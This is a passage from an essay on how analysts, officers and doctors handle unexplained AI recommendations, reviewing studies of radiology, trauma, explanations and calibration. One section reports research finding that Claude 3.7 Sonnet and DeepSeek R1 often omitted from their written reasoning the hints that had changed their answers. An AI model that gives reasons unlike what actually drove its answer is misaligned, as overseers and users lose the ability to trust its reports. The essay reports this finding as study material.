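Researchers call the Israeli participants' preference "aversion," a term that suggests an error. But as Shereshevsky explains, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. An officer who refuses a lawful strike has therefore broken no legal duty to attack, though she may have made a military mistake. Armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons.

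Whether it was a mistake depends partly on how likely the identification is to be right. Suppose that hitting a genuine target has a value *B*, that attacking a wrongly identified person does harm *H*, and that the strike will do harm *C* to bystanders in either case. The officer should approve only if the probability that the target is genuine is higher than

$$p^{*} = \frac{H + C}{B + H}$$

The numbers in the table are invented, with *B* and *H* both set at 100. Nobody can measure lives and military gains on one agreed scale, but the example shows how the same officer could reach different answers. She believes human analysts' identifications are right 85 per cent of the time and the AI's 75 per cent.

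| Harm to bystanders | Probability needed | Human source (85%) | AI source (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | Approve | Approve |
| 60 | 80% | Approve | Refuse |

She treats the two sources differently only when a strike is likely to cause a lot of harm to bystanders. This broadly matches *Black Box Warfare*, where the preference for human sources was strongest when collateral damage was high. Someone could therefore produce the study's result by weighing the evidence consistently, with no special dislike of machines. If source data persuaded her that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, she would approve both strikes.

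Her refusal is an error of judgement only if she underrated the AI. If its true accuracy is 75 per cent, she was right to refuse and the source data misled her. The reported results do not show whether the participants underrated the AI.

An officer often will not know exactly how accurate the AI is. If she knows only that it is right between 60 and 95 per cent of the time, she can still approve a strike that requires 55 per cent accuracy. She cannot tell whether a strike that requires 80 per cent is justified, so neither approving nor refusing it is a clear mistake. The system's opacity makes it harder for her to narrow the range.

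#### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Lavender's reported error rate, even if correct, could change without any change to the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that a system of this kind would give a likelihood rather than a yes or no. Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people have high scores and 5 per cent of them are civilians, while another 1,000 have medium scores and 40 per cent of them are civilians. Adding the second group would double the list and raise the number of civilians wrongly included from 50 to 450.

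The war could also change what the data mean. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications that described linking people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. Human Rights Watch cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. If the system did use such signs, accuracy results from before the war might not hold after bombing forced hundreds of thousands of civilians to move and borrow phones.

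A more accurate system could still make more mistakes in total if the number of targets rose enough. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) reports on a position paper by two researchers at the Open University of Israel, who considered a system that made 90 per cent fewer errors per target. If the number of targets rose 300-fold, misidentifications would rise 30-fold. The researchers add that even officials with access to the raw intelligence may be unable to reconstruct why the system chose a target, because the choice can depend on correlations among millions of variables.

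An officer who judges one target at a time cannot see that total. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that limited capacity used to keep armies' strikes well below what the law allowed, and that AI removes this limit by producing lawful targets faster than people could. One remedy they consider is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that such a rule would fail if it encouraged the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

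A fixed limit on expected harm would make many refusals a matter of policy, much as an accepted error rate does for approvals. It would also shorten some deliberations, because an officer would refuse any strike above the limit unless someone could rebut the presumption against it, and so would not have to decide how much to trust an unexplained score. She would still have to judge the identification when the expected harm was below the limit.

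Delay has different consequences here than in air defence. The Patriot crew in Kuwait believed that a missile would hit them within a minute, while an officer who does not approve a planned strike usually loses an opportunity that may or may not return. In Talbert's scene, a commander might refuse the strike because the evidence is too weak, or might still be asking for another image when the aircraft run short of fuel and turn back. Only the second response is a failure to decide, but the two cases cannot be told apart from a record of completed strikes.

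## Doctors facing unexplained AI diagnoses

Hospitals are easier to study than targeting cells because researchers can sit beside doctors while they work. Like analysts, doctors are trained experts who make decisions with serious consequences, often quickly, and answer personally for mistakes. Many now receive diagnoses from AI systems that give no reasons. In the studies, unexplained disagreement from the AI could make doctors doubt themselves and take longer, but they nearly always reached a decision.

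### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital. From January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no explanations. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

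| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Mammograms from several angles | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the tool showed | A circle around a suspicious spot | A symbol on a suspicious spot | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Doubt before seeing the result | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept the first answer |

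The tools disagreed with the doctors in most cases. Tools and doctors roughly agreed on bone age only about a third of the time. The cancer tools most often marked spots that the radiologist had not. Doctors then tried to guess why. One breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some flecks of calcium and ignored others that looked identical. A children's radiologist wondered whether she was the one who didn't know how to read bone ages.

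Doctors in all three departments became more doubtful, but only the chest radiologists regularly resolved their doubts. One of them examined three spots that the tool had marked and he had not, then accepted two and rejected the third. His colleagues also tended to finish more confident than they had started, even when they overruled the tool.

Breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. After years of seeing AI marks that they considered useless, they rarely looked closely at new ones. The children's radiologists did look again, but learned nothing. One estimated a boy's bone age at eight or nine, while the tool estimated close to ten. She searched the X-ray for the reason, found none and kept her estimate.

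#### Why the chest radiologists used the results

The chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, a small spot that may be cancerous, and the AI tool circled places for them to check. They could then scroll through the neighbouring slices of the scan to tell a nodule, which disappears abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. This let them find out whether the tool was right without knowing why it had drawn the circle.

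For breast radiologists, the harder problem was deciding whether an abnormality they could already see was malignant, so a symbol on tissue they had just examined gave them little help. The pediatric radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age, so they could not check a result such as "11 years 8 months".

The same difference could affect the analyst with the satellite image. If the software draws a box around a vehicle she overlooked, she can look at it and judge for herself. If it labels a vehicle a launcher when she has already decided it is a fuel truck, she may have nothing to check except the same image. Opacity should therefore delay her less when software finds objects than when it classifies them. The signals intelligence collector whom Dorton and Harper interviewed had reached a similar conclusion and used a system for flagging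 but not for classification.

The hospital study cannot show which difference between the departments mattered most, because their tasks, workloads, images and tools all differed. It also does not show that the chest radiologists were more accurate, since the researchers lacked full information on what later happened to patients. Lebovitz and colleagues call the breast radiologists' use of AI "unengaged", but these radiologists sometimes had good reason to dismiss the AI's results, such as an earlier scan showing the same harmless-looking mass.

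#### Extra time, with and without the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues report that the tools slowed doctors in every department, even on simple cases. They do not compare reading times with and without AI, so the size of the delay is unknown. They also do not describe anyone who was unable to reach a diagnosis because of a tool.

Radiologists also hesitated before they saw any AI result. One asked a physician on the phone for time to look more closely at a scan, and another told students that radiologists sometimes order more imaging because they "really can't decide". The difficulty of the work therefore caused some of the hesitation in these departments.

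One chest radiologist delayed her report because the lung AI tool failed to load. She messaged and then phoned a technician, started on another case while she waited, and finally wrote the report reluctantly without the AI result. An analyst who had come to depend on an opaque system might also wait during an outage.

### How long disagreement takes

A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), measured the time that the American study did not. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. If they judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to reconsider.

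Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations with an alert, 30 seconds when the software gave no clear result, and 16 seconds when it labelled the mammogram normal. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted.

If each alert added 69 seconds, the difference between 99 and 30, the alerts added about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer. This estimate is rough because mammograms that triggered alerts may have been harder to read anyway, and the second radiologist who reads every German mammogram might have caught some of the cancers. Even so, the hesitation seems to have been useful.

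The German radiologists may have taken alerts more seriously because alerts were rare, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of AI-supported examinations. The American breast tool disagreed with doctors in a large majority of the cases the researchers saw. The software and screening systems also differed. The German research team included people from the company that makes the software.

Most studies do not separately time cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that few studies measured reporting time. AI cut it from 170 to 66 seconds in one study and raised it from about 4.0 to 4.7 minutes in another. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, a randomised study, found that AI support shortened decisions by about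 10 seconds, or 12 per cent.

An average time saving can hide delays in the cases where a tool and a doctor disagree. Suppose a tool saves 10 seconds in each of 95 cases where it agrees with the doctor and adds 69 seconds in each of five where it disagrees. Over the 100 cases, it saves about ten minutes. A security agency that measured only the total would conclude that its software had made analysts faster, and would miss the delays when the software contradicted them.

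*World of ScoreCraft* (2025) timed much smaller decisions by sleep technologists, who classify a night's recording in short segments. On standard recordings, they took 0.3 seconds longer over a segment when the AI's recommendation was wrong, about 13 per cent of the average decision time. They apparently slowed down when something looked wrong, which is when extra time is most useful.

Doctors' comments describe both useful and unpleasant hesitation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 158 participants left written comments after an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Seven said the AI had made them think harder or reconsider the case, and one of these felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Six others described confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested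 several conflicting treatments, which resembles the conflict between options that Tversky and Shafir studied. Thirteen comments are too few to establish how common either reaction was.

#### Whether doctors were right to reject the advice

Extra time helps more if doctors can tell which answer is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96 per cent of the time. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32 per cent of the time.

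In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, by contrast, the doctors were usually right. On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were correct in 76. This count favours the doctors because it includes only disagreements shared by most of the radiologists, which excludes mistakes made by just one. Still, the two results show that reluctance to follow AI can be an error with one tool and good judgement with another.

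### Speed and accuracy under a clock

In timed military tasks, people relied more on an automated aid when they were hurried. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked whether the timing of the advice also matters in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They recruited members of the public online to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules, and the player chose one medicine.

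The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 per cent of the time. With half marks for the inferior medicine, its accuracy was 70 per cent. Some players saw its advice immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it, as the radiologists did. A third group got a random mixture of immediate advice, later advice and none, and a smaller group had no AI.

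The first experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Once they had worked with the clock, they stayed fast without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. For the second experiment, the researchers assigned 316 people to either a clock or no clock for a single 20-minute session. The clock suggested 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut anyone off. In the table, "bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that players adopted.

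| Advice | Clock | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| Immediately | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Mixture | No | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Immediately | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | Yes | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Under time pressure, players who gave an answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer than those who saw it immediately. They followed bad advice less often, but their accuracy was about the same. In urgent decisions, the extra time would be hard to justify on average.

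The extra time helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of players who followed bad advice most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 55 per cent with immediate advice and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. This was an exploratory analysis of players who received the mixture, so it needs repeating. It suggests that requiring every analyst to record her own judgement first would slow down some people who gain little from it.

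The experiment provides less evidence about opacity because Swaroop and colleagues did not test advice given without a reason. The AI named a symptom that supported its recommendation, and players could check it against the rules on the screen. The players were also not doctors, and their mistakes harmed only imaginary aliens.

A randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, also compared AI as a first and a second opinion for clinicians. They averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers removed six participants who had not followed instructions, all from the group that saw the AI's opinion second. The trial is therefore weak evidence that forming an opinion first slows clinicians down.

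*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. They were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Time pressure did not significantly change how often they showed automation bias, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Trauma decisions against a countdown

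The best medical evidence on failing to decide comes from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers from six health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. Participants heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to decide, no later than 30 seconds after it ended, whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other treatments.

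Each participant handled three cases without AI and three with a display that organised the child's injuries and vital signs and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, once the report had ended, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on transfusion and surgery. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

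Participants were more likely to decide correctly with both the information display and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). The display alone made no significant difference, and neither did adding recommendations to it. Neither form of help changed how long people took to give their first or final answer.

Participants ran out of time before answering in only 8 of 816 decisions (1 per cent). Three of these were among the 408 decisions assigned recommendations and five among the 408 without them. Eight cases are too few to rule out a slight effect, but there is no sign that recommendations caused paralysis.

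That result is weaker than it looks. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have slowed them down. Designers of military software could face the same problem, since giving advice earlier would mean basing it on less information.

How much the recommendations improved accuracy is also uncertain. Participants who chose their final answer while the report was still playing were right 64 per cent of the time in the recommendation cases and 55 per cent with the information display alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. The 64 per cent figure is slightly raised because it excludes wrong answers that participants later corrected, but chance or differences between the cases may also explain some of the gap.

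Participants who did see a recommendation usually kept their first answer. They changed only 15 of 66 wrong answers after a correct recommendation, an under-reliance rate of 77 per cent, and two of 31 right answers after a wrong recommendation, an over-reliance rate of 6 per cent. The West Point study lacks this kind of calculation. These experts therefore often rejected good advice, though they rarely failed to decide.

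Their comments show why being contradicted by the AI might still cause delay in a real emergency. One surgeon found it "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. An emergency doctor welcomed being made to stop and think, even if the AI was wrong. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of going against the AI in real time. Others worried that overruling it could have legal consequences or make their team trust them less.

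Doctors may also worry that patients will be less willing to follow their advice if they play down an AI finding. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* asked people to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan. About 48 per cent chose to follow a radiologist who played down an AI finding, compared with 63 per cent when no AI was involved. There was no such drop when the radiologist played up a finding. An analyst who dismisses an alarm might lose her commander's confidence in the same way, even if she is right.

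### What carries over to security work

Lebovitz and colleagues say their findings are relevant to critical decisions such as targeted military attacks. The findings apply most closely to an analyst who has already formed a view and then receives a contradictory AI result without an explanation. She is likely to doubt herself, and other evidence could help her resolve the conflict. The medical evidence is less useful for predicting how long her doubt would last or how much harm the delay would do.

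Doctors often have a better chance than analysts to learn which AI results to trust, because a biopsy or later scan can show who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used follow-up imaging to examine five years of disagreements between radiologists and AI over pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The highest rates at which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected fell at first and later partly recovered. The paper suggests that radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much early on and then become more independent.

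An analyst may never learn whether the vehicle under the netting was a launcher. Without that feedback, she could keep checking a reliable system too much or trusting an unreliable one. Doctors have only a partial advantage, since the American radiologists often did not learn what happened to their patients either.

An adversary, unlike a tumour, might also try to fool the software. In the earlier example of a launcher detector, about 95 per cent of alarms were true when half the vehicles were launchers. If the adversary adds one inflatable decoy for every launcher, and the software marks decoys as often as real launchers, only about 49 per cent of alarms will be true. The analyst now has good reason to hesitate, even though the software has not changed. Looking at the same image again may not help her, and she might need a heat sensor to tell a rubber decoy from a launcher with its engine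 running.

Doctors can also consult colleagues more freely than analysts can. In the German programme, if either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, both discussed it with at least one senior radiologist. The American radiologists could question one another's reasoning, but not the tool's. An analyst can consult only colleagues with the right clearance, and there may be nobody available on a night shift.

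A radiologist who cannot decide can often order another scan. This has drawbacks, but the patient can usually come back, while a launcher may be gone in six minutes. Trauma care is closer to security work in this respect because a bleeding child cannot wait. In the trauma experiment, though, no child was at risk, and a doctor who ran out of time only failed to enter an answer on a screen.

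## Whether explanations, track records and training help

The doctors in the trauma experiment almost always decided in time, but they kept most of their wrong answers even after the AI had given them the right one. Designers and officials usually propose three remedies: software that explains its recommendations, records of how well it has done, and training. In experiments, explanations have often failed to make people more accurate and have sometimes slowed them down. Showing people an AI's track record has raised their reliance on it or their stated trust in it more than their accuracy. Two minutes of training improved security officials' estimates, but those officials had no AI advice to consider. None of the experiments tested whether a remedy would help someone who could not decide.

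### Explanations take time to read

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, with intelligence analysts among the intended users. Two popular methods from that period, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature of a case contributed to a model's answer. For the analyst with the satellite image, the result might be a short list with the vehicle's length at the top and the netting below it.

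Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security agency, wanted to know whether such lists would make cybersecurity analysts faster and more accurate. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) tested the lists on 200 non-analysts recruited online. Each person judged whether each of 80 emails was spam after seeing a model's verdict. The verdict appeared either alone or with three or seven features of the email, such as a link or urgent wording, and a graph or table showing their importance.

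None of the displays made people more accurate than the verdict alone did, and the seven-feature table made them slower. People who saw more features were also more likely to agree with the model when it wrongly passed a spam email as harmless. This effect was strongest among those whose model was right 88 per cent of the time.

That last result needs to be replicated, because each person in the 88 per cent group saw only one such miss with each type of display. Stites and colleagues also created the model's errors artificially, by reversing its answer and leaving the features unchanged. With a genuine error, users would see the features that had misled the model, which might make the wrong answer more convincing or help them see what had gone wrong.

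A list of features can persuade people of a wrong answer because they can confirm every item without learning how well the items distinguish that answer from the alternatives. Suppose the software labels a vehicle a launcher and lists a long chassis, a raised rear section and netting. The analyst finds all three in the image and feels that she has checked the label. But if 90 per cent of launchers in the area have all three features and 60 per cent of fuel trucks do too, and she initially thought the two equally likely, finding them should raise her estimate that it is a launcher only from 50 to 60 per cent.

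She also has to read the list, find each feature and work out what it means, which takes time even when the label is right. Information about uncertainty can also slow decisions. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, cite an experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lim in which people took longer to decide after learning how uncertain a model's inputs were, but made no better decisions.

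The British exercise with Pan seems to show the opposite, since analysts who could read how it searched had fewer long pauses. Pan's descriptions answered a question that was already delaying the analysts, whereas the Sandia table gave people more to read during a task they could do without the table. This suggests that explanations will save more time if users can open them when stuck than if they appear with every answer. Hood's finding that professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see is consistent with this, although it concerns accuracy rather than speed.

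The Sandia test also found that people with little trust in automation took longer to answer than others did but were just as likely to go along with the model. Most studies of advice would miss this kind of hesitation, because a count of rejected recommendations would show no difference between the two groups. The extra time may not have come from distrust of this particular model, since people who distrust machines may be more careful in general.

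### Understanding a system well enough to overrule it

Altintas and colleagues tested explanations in a task with a clear financial result. Their 609 participants managed an imaginary bread shop and chose how many loaves to order each day without knowing demand. In 30 of the rounds, most of them could keep their own order or switch to one recommended by an AI. The table shows how often they switched and how much they trusted the AI at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7.

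| What participants learned about the AI | Followed its advice | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.1 |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% | 4.2 |
| How it calculated each order | 39.9% | 3.9 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.3 |
| Its running profit beside their own | 48.2% | 4.8 |

People who received both explanations followed the AI significantly less often than those who received only general information. People who received only the explanation of the calculation also followed it less often, but that difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.074). Following the AI less was a mistake, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than it did, and participants could have earned about 10 per cent more on average by always taking its advice.

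Altintas and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that people who could follow the calculation came to believe they could improve on it. They also describe a field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues at a retail company that was replacing a simple stock-ordering formula with a neural network. Managers followed the neural network more often than the formula, although they could not see how the network worked. In interviews, they said they had used their understanding of the formula to confirm what they already thought. The two systems may have differed in quality as well as opacity, so the comparison does not show that opacity itself helped.

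Explanations therefore led people to accept wrong answers in the spam test and to reject good ones in the bread shop. People did not match their reliance to the quality of the advice in either case. It is also unclear whether the source data in the Israeli experiments, or the warning about the soldier detector, helped people tell good advice from bad.

The bread shop experiment also shows that stated trust can be a poor guide to whether people follow an AI. Participants followed the AI in 48 per cent of rounds when demand varied widely, compared with 38 per cent when demand was steady, yet they reported trusting it less (3.8 against 4.8). They may have lost even more confidence in their own orders than in the AI's. An agency that surveyed its analysts about trust could therefore misjudge which systems they used.

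### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which an analyst can read more easily than a table of features. But the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for newer ones.

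An omission like this could badly mislead an analyst. Suppose a language model processes a folder of reports and identifies the vehicle as a launcher. Its explanation cites the length of the chassis, but the deciding factor was a colleague's note in the folder that called the vehicle a launcher. The analyst would count the model's answer as a second opinion when it only repeated her colleague's. She could measure the chassis and find the stated reason accurate without discovering the problem.

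The model's stated reasons can be useful to an analyst as claims to check, especially if they cite reports she can open. But it is dangerous to treat the reasons as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

### Scores that show where to look

A confidence score gives no reasons, but it can save time if it shows which answers need checking. To do this, the score has to be calibrated, so that answers scored at 0.87 are right about 87 per cent of the time. Many neural networks give high scores even when they are wrong.

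*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, a study by Meyers, Murry and colleagues with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared the two kinds of model. The 130 participants had 15 seconds to check a page of 15 pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs, usually with about three mistakes. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower.

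Participants who worked with a calibrated model were several times as likely to comment that it was accurate when it was confident. One estimated that about 95 per cent of the green labels were right and about 95 per cent of the yellow ones wrong. These comments do not measure speed, but Meyers and colleagues report that earlier experiments by the same group linked calibrated models to better performance and faster decisions.

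Such a model might help people waste less time on answers that were right. With 15 seconds for 15 pictures, a person has one second for each. If four pictures have yellow borders and all three mistakes are among them, she can ignore the rest and spend almost four seconds on each of the four, even though she knows nothing more about how the model works.

With this approach, the analyst will miss any mistake that has a green border. A model calibrated on vehicles in the open may also be badly overconfident about vehicles under netting, and an adversary could design decoys that get high scores. She therefore has good reason to trust the border only if the model did well in the latest tests on the kind of image she is viewing.

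### Outcomes and running totals

People can also judge an opaque system by its results. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which features influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had actually wanted a second date.

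Learning the outcomes raised the weight people put on the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by at most about half as much, and not reliably. Learning the outcomes also made people more accurate, but the gain was small and statistically significant only in the first experiment. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. Ahn and colleagues do not report whether outcomes or explanations made anyone faster.

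The figures for people who saw no explanations show why extra reliance brought so little extra accuracy.

| | Without outcomes | With outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average error after seeing the AI's prediction | −14.6% | −18.5% |
| Share of predictions that improved | 57% | 57% |
| Change in error where predictions improved | −30.7% | −43.3% |
| Share of predictions that got worse | 21% | 23% |
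| Change in error where predictions got worse | +62.3% | +71.7% |

People who learned the outcomes seem to have moved further towards the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their average performance still improved because the AI was usually better than they were. They had only ten couples to learn from, so they had little chance to discover where the AI was weak.

Bad outcomes could also drive people away from good advice. In an exploratory analysis, participants who did worse because they followed the AI gave its advice less weight for the next couple, and their next prediction was also less accurate. The students who stopped using a soldier detector after seeing it fail reacted similarly.

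A running total should reduce this problem, because one bad result has less effect on it. In the bread shop experiment, participants who could compare the AI's cumulative profit with their own trusted it more. They followed it in 48 per cent of rounds, against 45 per cent for those with only general information, a difference that could be due to chance. Altintas and colleagues recruited this group four months after the others, so differences between the participants may partly explain the higher trust.

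In the convoy example, an analyst could see from a running total that acting on every alert is the better policy. Three vehicles in a hundred on the road conceal launchers, and about 64 per cent of the alerts are false. If she judged the policy one alert at a time, she would see it fail more often than it succeeded and might abandon it. Over 100 alerts, losses on the scale used earlier would total about 2,570 if she acted on every alert and about 3,580 if she ignored them all.

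### Why analysts rarely learn the outcome

Intelligence analysts often cannot find out whether a judgement was right, because the subjects of their reports reveal nothing. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that the important events in national security are rare, that officials seldom put a number on their uncertainty, and that the most important judgements are often classified. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If a general gives an attack a 70 per cent chance of success and it fails, he may have judged badly or been unlucky.

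The outcomes analysts do learn may be a biased sample. If a unit inspects vehicles only after an analyst reports a launcher, she will hear about her false alarms but not about the launchers she mistook for fuel trucks. She could conclude that the software flags too many launchers even though she is missing real ones.

Small samples make this worse. Suppose she learns whether 20 of the software's labels were correct, and 17 of them were, or 85 per cent. A system that is right only 75 per cent of the time would do at least that well in about 23 per cent of samples of 20. In the earlier example of an officer approving strikes, the difference between 75 and 85 per cent accuracy changed the decision when the harm to bystanders was high.

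Agencies could partly overcome this by testing analysts and software together on images with known answers. Friedman found that officials showed similar biases when assessing current facts and when predicting events, so a test with immediate answers can reveal habits that would take years to detect from forecasts. The images would have to resemble current targets, including any decoys. Otherwise, analysts would learn how far to trust the software under outdated conditions.

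### Two minutes of training

Friedman's study is mainly about overconfidence. At four military education institutions, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time.

A randomly selected group first spent an average of two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their Brier score, where lower is better, averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. More cautious estimates accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement. Friedman's scale runs from 0 to 1, half the range used for the forecasting advice in the Logg experiment.

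The improvement is real but modest. An official who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than either group's average. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

This training's effect on someone with an AI recommendation is also uncertain. The professionals in the Logg experiment gave little weight to advice from any source, and less confidence in their own judgement might have made them more willing to use it. But doubt might also lead an official to ask for another check. The effect on a decision depends on the probability required to act. An official whose estimate falls from 90 to 60 per cent should still act on a convoy alert, which requires only 29 per cent, but should now refuse a strike that requires 80 per cent.

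Some analysts may need training to be more confident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were systematically underconfident. Those forecasts came from real work, whereas the officials Friedman studied gave quick answers to a survey. Telling the Canadian analysts to be more cautious would probably have made their estimates worse and given them another reason to delay. An agency should measure its analysts' errors before deciding which way to correct them.

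The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever a question proposed. Some surveys asked half of a group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. The label "launcher" may bias an analyst in the same way. Asking her to divide 100 per cent among "launcher", "fuel truck" and "something else" would make her consider the alternatives and take much less time than a full review of the evidence.

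### What senior officers say they would trust

Training might also teach officers what a system can do and who controls it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested which of these facts affect trust by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a powerful adversary and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate the effect of each feature separately.

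On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, when the technology killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by about the same amount. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

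An officer could learn all of these facts about a system without knowing why it had made a particular recommendation. But the descriptions did not vary how well the system explained itself, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would accept opacity in return for precision. It also did not measure decisions or the time they took. Since trust and use moved in opposite directions in the bread shop, Lushenko's results are weak evidence of what the officers would do in a crisis.

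The effect of regulation may have as much to do with blame as with reliability. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted the technology somewhat more, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). Lushenko suggests that such approval might help shield commanders when something goes wrong. If so, clear rules could reduce one cause of delay, because an officer who had followed an approved procedure could cite it at an inquiry even if the software had given no reason for its recommendation.

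### Rules about reliance and delay

Existing rules focus more on overreliance on AI than on underuse. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls on states to mitigate automation bias but has no matching provision for people who reject good advice or decide too late. In the United States, neither Directive 505 nor the June 2026 memorandum on faster adoption specifies when an analyst should follow a particular label.

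Directive 203, an older rule that is not about AI, sets a standard of timeliness. An analyst who kept checking the image until the vehicle had gone would have failed to meet it, whatever the software had recommended. The directive does not specify how much checking is enough.

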